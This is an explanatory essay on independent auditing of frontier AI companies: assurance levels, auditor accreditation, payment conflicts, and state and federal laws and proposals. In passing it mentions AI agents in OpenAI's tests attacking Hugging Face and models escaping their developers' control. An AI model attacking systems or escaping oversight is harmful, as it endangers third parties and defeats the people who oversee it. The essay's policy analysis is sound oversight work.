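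The board's own statistics are hard to interpret because a falling count of deficiencies could mean that auditors have become more careful or that inspectors have become more lenient. Its inspectors recently reported far fewer deficiencies at the four largest firms. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) doubts that better auditing explains the drop, partly because the board did not publish a study of the causes, although it had published one for an improvement the year before. The board is also politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision failed in the Senate.

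### What an AI audit would examine

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote the AI proposal with 47 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every part of it. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or the insurer AIUC, all of which could gain business from it.

The auditors would check a frontier developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would not cover most capability claims in product announcements, except where a safety claim depends on them.

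The audit would cover the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct and still mislead. A company's public product may be well protected while an internal version with fewer safeguards is not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. A company may also secure its public service but leave the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, exposed on an internal server. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, or combine safe components into an unsafe system. Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

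Much of this information is confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean rooms" that companies use when they negotiate a merger, where a few people may examine secret documents but cannot take them away. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors can, so the company would gain nothing by withholding information. The auditor would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed.

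### Four levels of assurance, applied to one claim

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, with each successive level requiring the auditor to take less on trust. Although they designed the levels for safety and security, the same methods could test a capability claim, such as a developer's announcement that, in its own tests, its model matched or beat experienced lawyers on 70 percent of legal tasks.

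For limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing several versions of the model through the developer's programming interface. She can switch the safety filters on and off, interview some key staff, and read a small number of internal documents. She could give the model fresh legal tasks, have lawyers judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, and check whether the result is close to 70 percent. But she must mostly rely on the company's account of its own tests. If the company ran them 20 times and published the best score, she would probably not find out.

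**Moderate assurance.** The audit takes months. The auditor sees part of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and some of the training data, and she interviews people in several departments. She repeats some of the company's tests and uses statistical signatures to check that the model she examined is the one on sale. She can detect cherry-picked results if her samples include them. For example, if the company has logs of 200 test runs and never published the poor scores from ten of them, an auditor who picks 20 logs at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the ten. She has no chance if the company has deleted those logs, because at this level she still assumes that it is not trying to deceive her.

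Under high assurance, the auditor works with the company for years, has full access to its models and training data, and may examine any system or decision. She could search all the training data for the test questions. She could also compare the computing power the company used with the work it declared, which should reveal a large secret training run. The company could still deceive her by tampering with her monitoring tools.

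At the **very high assurance** level, the auditors assume that the company may be cheating with considerable resources. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal any tampering, and take apart samples of the hardware. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, so it would be excessive for checking a score for legal work.

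| Level | Estimated cost | When it might be ready, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| Moderate | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
| Very high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment soon |

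The proposal describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. It describes high assurance as at least very difficult at the time of writing and very high assurance as infeasible. It recommends limited assurance for every frontier developer and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 have some of the access that moderate assurance requires, but OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may interview makes that level harder to reach.

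More access makes it harder for the company to fool the auditor, but it does not make the test a better measure of legal skill. If the tasks were all short memoranda, an auditor could confirm the 70 percent with very high assurance, and a law firm would still not know whether the model could run a case. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine construct validity, but that requires people who understand legal work more than access to the company's computers.

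Lower levels of audit are also much better at finding mistakes than fraud. Financial auditors have struggled for years with an "expectations gap", because the public believes an audit guarantees honest accounts while the auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A label such as "limited assurance" may narrow the gap among experts, but a customer who sees "audited" in an advertisement may not ask what level of audit was done.

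### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise the auditors. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It would also inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit people who could earn far more at the companies under audit. To prevent any one interest from controlling it, several governments would appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

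A separate accreditation programme would certify individuals at several levels. All candidates would learn the basics of AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and could then specialise in areas such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation by employing certified staff and maintaining good quality management. People without a certificate could still do technical work under an accredited auditor. The programme would also train academics to increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues also favour having lead auditors sign their findings, as actuaries do, and cite evidence that this improved financial audits.

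Such a board would have all three of a certifier's powers over auditors, but it could not use them to stop an AI company from releasing a model. The accounting system works because listed companies must be audited. An AI company could ignore the new board unless a law, a large customer or an insurer required an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits for the AI they buy, especially in health and defence, but not every developer sells to governments. They also discuss legal mandates, which some American states have begun to consider or adopt.

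### Letting private regulators compete

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", which would give private firms a different role. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve it. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients did too much harm.

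Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would write the detailed rules for its clients and penalise those that broke them. The advantage is that it could change its rules as soon as it found a better test, without waiting for a legislature. Competition would also reward regulators that achieved the required outcome at lower cost.

It would also reward lenient regulators, so the plan depends on the government noticing when one fails. That is difficult for rare disasters. Suppose the government allows one disaster per 1,000 models a year, and a regulator oversees 20 models so laxly that their true rate is one per 100. The regulator would still have a 55 percent chance of going three years without a disaster. Exaggerated capability claims would be easier to catch. The government could require advertised scores to be within three points of an independent retest, retest a random sample every month,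 and soon discover which regulators let their clients exaggerate.

### When the examined company pays

Under both plans, a company could choose and pay its own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its highest rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year.

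The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so bad incentives were not the only cause. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals would have lost customers. The agencies had once charged investors, but switched to charging issuers around 1970. By then, photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A buyer-funded certifier of AI claims would have the same problem, because one customer could post the certifier's findings online.

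The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) illustrates a different weakness. European law required PIP to have an outside body certify its quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company's founder later went to prison, and courts spent years considering whether TÜV had been negligent.

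PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV, but TÜV could have missed the industrial silicone even if someone else had paid it. A patient argued in court that TÜV could have discovered the silicone from PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which showed that the company had bought too little approved gel for the implants it made. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to check such records or make surprise visits, but had to act if there were signs of a problem. European rules now require unannounced audits. High assurance for AI would apply the same kind of cross-check to computing power.

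### Would the remedies remove the conflict?

The AI evaluators' standard AEF-1 already forbids payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still worry about getting the next contract. They discuss several other arrangements without choosing one, and want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

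Developers could pay for audits through a common fund. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer's $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, enough for about 20 audits with moderate assurance at the lowest estimated price. The developer would no longer pay its auditor directly, but if it could still choose the auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to please it.

Having a third party assign the auditors would solve that problem. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea, and the existing system stayed in place. The best evidence that assignment works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the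 auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements. A company's safety culture is also harder to remeasure than pollution, though a benchmark score may be no harder. The Gujarat auditors had a legal reason to be in the factory. If an AI company can refuse to admit an auditor, even an assigned auditor will still have to worry about access.

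Cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between an auditor and a company it audits, make it less likely that an auditor will go easy on a future employer. They do not change who pays the auditor, and would have done little to change the rating agencies. They would also keep many of the most knowledgeable people out of a small field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks without leading an audit. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit.

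Financial auditors also limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. An auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven to keep each below 15 percent. Few companies build frontier models, so an AI auditor would need a higher limit or a lot of other work.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. They have a financial reason to want accurate ones, except where a disaster would exceed their capital.

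Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would therefore remove most of the commercial conflict, provided that the law also guaranteed access. Brundage and colleagues come close to this for high assurance, saying that the money must come from someone other than the company. The PCAOB's record is somewhat reassuring for the lower levels, since its inspections improved financial audits even though companies kept paying for them.

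### Certifying the auditors themselves

Besides paying auditors differently, a government could decide who may call themselves one. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, set standards for it or train others to do so. The interviewees broadly agreed that an AI auditor needs technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and an understanding of how organisations manage risk. They thought hardly anyone would have all three in depth, so a team should do the work. This counts against relying on personal certificates, because a team can have the right mix of skills even if no member would pass an examination in all of them.

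Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certification, but they also described ways it could fail. Clients who cannot judge an auditor's work may be no better at judging the auditor's certificate. One interviewee said some certificates "just look nice". Experienced auditors who already have plenty of work may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Auditors' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. A general certificate might also give its holder false confidence in a specialised field such as finance or medicine.

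The interviewees agreed even less about who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. To reduce these problems, Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialities. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke the rules.

Several private bodies already offer credentials. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in 2023, offers training and a code of conduct. None of them can stop an uncertified person from auditing an AI system. In a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools themselves need certification before they go on sale.

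The British government wants to turn this work into a profession, partly for economic reasons. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* puts the British market for AI assurance (auditing, testing and related services) at £1.01 billion in 2024. It also gives a government forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year. In September 2025 the government published DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which promised a consortium to lay the foundations for the profession. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, chairs the consortium. The consortium's tasks include developing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and studying what information auditors need from the companies they assess.

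According to Bourne and Leader's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the government has started with voluntary standards and left formal certification or accreditation for later. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes an event the industry association held on 28 September 2026 to review the first year. The plans still did not reserve any AI auditing for qualified people. The American software engineering examination failed partly because so little work required it, and a British certificate could fail too unless customers ask for it.

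Accreditation of organisations is further along. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The firms would answer to an outside authority, but the scheme could not make the standard more demanding. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria by "doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

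## Outside auditors in state laws, federal bills and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September, and later that month leaders of six companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. By November, at least three plans for a federal law were circulating in Congress.

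These measures mostly deal with catastrophic risk, so audits under them would not test whether Astra works like a sharp lawyer. They could test a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 percent or more on its test of bioweapons skills, and then announces that its newest model scored 45. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the test and got that score. She could also ask whether the test is good enough to reveal the skill, and whether 60 percent is a safe limit. If her job is only to compare the developer's conduct with its plan, she can confirm the score but cannot judge the test or the limit.

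### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, builds on existing laws in California and New York. All three states make the largest developers publish a safety plan, called a framework, and report serious incidents. Illinois goes further by making them hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

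The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages models it uses only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The final amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act relies on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws under which developers assess their own risks and publish the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that it does not require an annual audit.

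California's new laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organisations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to a California State Senate press release. The state must certify these organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on these laws.

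| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations | AI auditors, and companies that volunteer for assessment | Large frontier developers |
| Who may audit | An independent third party that the developer hires | Registered auditors, including certified verification organisations | No audit required |
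| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the act | Compliance with state law | Nothing |
| Who sees the report | State officials and the public, under the act's reporting and publication rules | At least the company that ordered it | The public sees only the developer's own disclosures |
| What follows a failure | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Any penalty in the state law that the company broke | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules |

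California has restricted AI auditing to registered auditors, which neither the British government nor the private credential schemes have done. California does not require anyone to buy an audit, but Illinois does. The two states' rules may end up complementing each other, because many large developers have their headquarters in California, and an auditor who examines one of them for Illinois will probably have to be on the Californian register. Virginia may add a third system, since its legislature has ordered a study of how to license verification organisations and could consider a bill in early 2027.

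An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two grades of standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The lower grade covered compliance with the law, and the higher one, which companies could have advertised, was for systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted law gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The agency will hear from working groups about which safety standards to use.

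### The 45 percent score under state law

In Illinois, the auditor could ask for the test records and check that the developer ran the test its framework describes. She could catch a developer that published a score of 45 percent when its model scored 65. If the test used multiple-choice questions that showed little about whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work, she might criticise it in her report. But her legal task is to audit compliance, and the developer would have complied.

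Her report might also come late, because a yearly audit can cover several models that are already on sale and some that the developer has already replaced. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, and the fines are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. If skipping the first audit counted as a single violation, the fine would be no more than the cost of the audit, although the fine for a second violation could be up to three times as high.

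New York does not require anyone outside the company to check the score. In California, the developer could volunteer for an assessment, which CIO Dive describes as a check of compliance with state law. California's standards could eventually require verifiers to do more than that, but the law does not take effect until January 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because large developers will operate in all three. That is probably right for safety frameworks and incident reports. The national standard for audits would come from Illinois alone, and a federal law could override it.

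### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed federal text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its audit rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The federal testing centre, CAISI, would license the auditors. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. CAISI could grant a licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete or a model the auditor had verified proved too dangerous. This scheme resembles the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

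Developers would need an audit every six months. They would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the auditor would have to report any important limits on that access. A lead auditor would sign each report and certify that it omits nothing material. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI.

The draft lets the developer choose the danger thresholds but requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. For the model that scored 45 percent, the auditor would have to consider whether the test could reveal the skill and whether 60 percent was a sensible limit. This comes much closer to verifying a capability claim than the Illinois audit does.

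Her standard would be odd, however. The draft defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits over a year and has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The definition also gives developers a reason to exaggerate benefits. An auditor who took the definition seriously would have to check some of the ordinary capability claims that the other measures ignore.

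An unfavourable audit would not by itself stop a release. A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, misleading CAISI about an audit or breaking its own framework. Releasing the model after hiding a score of 65 percent could lead to such fines, but the draft lists none for using a weak test and ignoring the auditor's advice to replace it. The auditor would have to alert the US attorney general if a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the rules.

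Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* presents the draft as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the June executive order. The draft would fill that gap more for Congress and CAISI than for customers, because it exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act. A hospital that wanted to know the auditor's opinion of a model would have to ask the developer.

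### Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's bill

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a system closer to the FDA's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards.

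The developer's 60 percent limit would then have little effect. NIST would decide how much skill is too much, an auditor would determine whether the model has that much, and a model without a successful audit would stay off the market. The proposal divides a certifier's three powers among several bodies and gives the company none of them. It also depends on NIST finding a reliable measure of danger, which Lyons and other critics of pre-market approval doubt anyone can do. Cantwell's plan is an outline of principles and does not yet specify details such as which models it covers.

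Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a harm listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model's release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

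An evaluator's finding that the test behind the 45 percent score was worthless would not be enough to block the release. The government would have to prove danger, whereas a drug company has to prove that its drug is safe. When harms are hard to measure, the side with the burden of proof will often lose. Officials would, however, have to present their evidence to a judge, a protection Anthropic lacked when the White House used export controls against Claude Fable.

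Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. But the bill concerns future risk, so a judge could in principle block a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

| | Great American AI Act | Cantwell's framework | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known form | Discussion draft | Statement of principles | Early private draft |
| Outside examiner | Auditor licensed by CAISI | Independent audit firm | Evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce |
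| Does the examiner verify claims about dangerous skills? | Yes, as part of judging whether safeguards are adequate | Yes, against federal standards | Probably, when reviewing models |
| Can the government stop a release? | Only by asking a court to enforce the act's rules | Yes, until the model passes an audit | Only through a federal judge |
| Would it override state law? | Yes, laws on model development | Crowell & Moring mention no override | Yes, some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

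None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. A new Congress meets in January, so any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Cantwell's party will then have a majority in the Senate, which should improve her plan's chances of getting a hearing.

### What would happen to the state laws

The Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Its definition of development includes deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds, so the act would probably remove the part of the Illinois audit that covers those decisions. States could still regulate what happens after release. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors, but courts would have to decide which state laws the act blocks.

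Some of the federal rules are stricter than the state ones and some are weaker. Federal audits would take place twice a year instead of once, and would examine whether the framework is adequate as well as compliance. But Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), while the federal draft allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

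The federal audit rules and the override would both expire three years after the act became law. Developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor, so they might go through only four or five audits before the requirement lapsed. That could be enough to find out whether the system works, but audit firms might hesitate to train specialists for a market that could disappear.

### The White House accord

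On 29 September 2026 the White House released the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it, along with Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text.

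Each company promises four "layers" of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will oversee everyone involved. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

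The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it meant to use an easy bioweapons test, and the test ran without a fault, the auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended. A more demanding auditor could argue that monitoring is meant to find dangerous skills, which an easy test cannot do. The accord is compatible with either view of the auditor's job.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards. The accord is voluntary, so it is at most "morally binding", as Trump described it. Its text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

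Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design, which is what Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that favour established assessors, but her criticism is easy to confirm from the accord's text. The accord would not rule out Accenture, which helps to sell Anthropic's products, as Anthropic's evaluator.

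### How outside assessment can go wrong

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology published two papers on these measures. One of them, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The laws and drafts cover important sources of catastrophe fairly well. Illinois's law and the Great American AI Act both include models that a company uses only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's bill is narrower, because its power to block a model covers biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, which the Great American AI Act includes.

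These measures address everyday harm much less well. A chatbot that tells people with a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room could hurt many of them without causing a catastrophe as these laws define it. Cantwell's framework is the main exception, and it would also let people challenge AI decisions about jobs, credit and health care and have a qualified person review them.

Whether the measures protect companies more than the public depends on their details. The Great American AI Act would shield a licensed auditor from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had examined, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. The shield does not cover developers. One argument for the shield is that no sensible firm would accept a $1 million contract that exposed it to a $1 billion claim. But it removes one of the penalties that keep financial auditors careful, leaving the loss of a licence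 as the main threat to AI auditors.

The center's example of a failed audit law is from New York City, which in 2021 ordered employers to have AI hiring tools audited. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied, and when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Illinois avoids most of that problem by defining frontier models by the amount of computing used in training, which leaves companies less room for interpretation. However, a developer could build a dangerous model with less computing and escape the audit.

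A clear scope does not improve an audit's tests, and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This difficulty matters most for the Great American AI Act and Cantwell's framework because they rely most on an auditor's judgment. The Illinois audit is easier to do well because it requires less.

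### Why the companies want auditors

Zuckerberg said at the White House that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord states that customers need the same confidence. In Akerlof's used-car market, an honest seller gains when buyers can tell its product from a bad one, which suggests that companies can be sincere in wanting to provide this confidence. Companies also want to avoid different rules in every state, and Anthropic presents its proposals as a way to prevent the gravest risks without stifling innovation.

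Less flattering explanations are that a voluntary promise can weaken the demand for a law, and that a federal law can remove a stricter state one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audit, and would make it hard for the government to keep Anthropic's models off the market. But it would also let outside evaluators report Anthropic to the government within days, which the company could have avoided by proposing nothing.

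Companies can also influence auditors through support other than cash. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The credits paid for work by a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A law that forbids only cash payments to evaluators would not cover this kind of support.

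The Great American AI Act would exempt any developer with less than $500 million in revenue from its audits. For a developer just above that line, two $1 million audits a year would cost 0.4 percent of revenue. The older suspicion that large companies welcome rules because small competitors cannot afford them therefore fits these proposals less well. Smaller companies could still be affected if customers began to expect an audit from everyone, which is why Desai wants standards that smaller companies can afford to meet.
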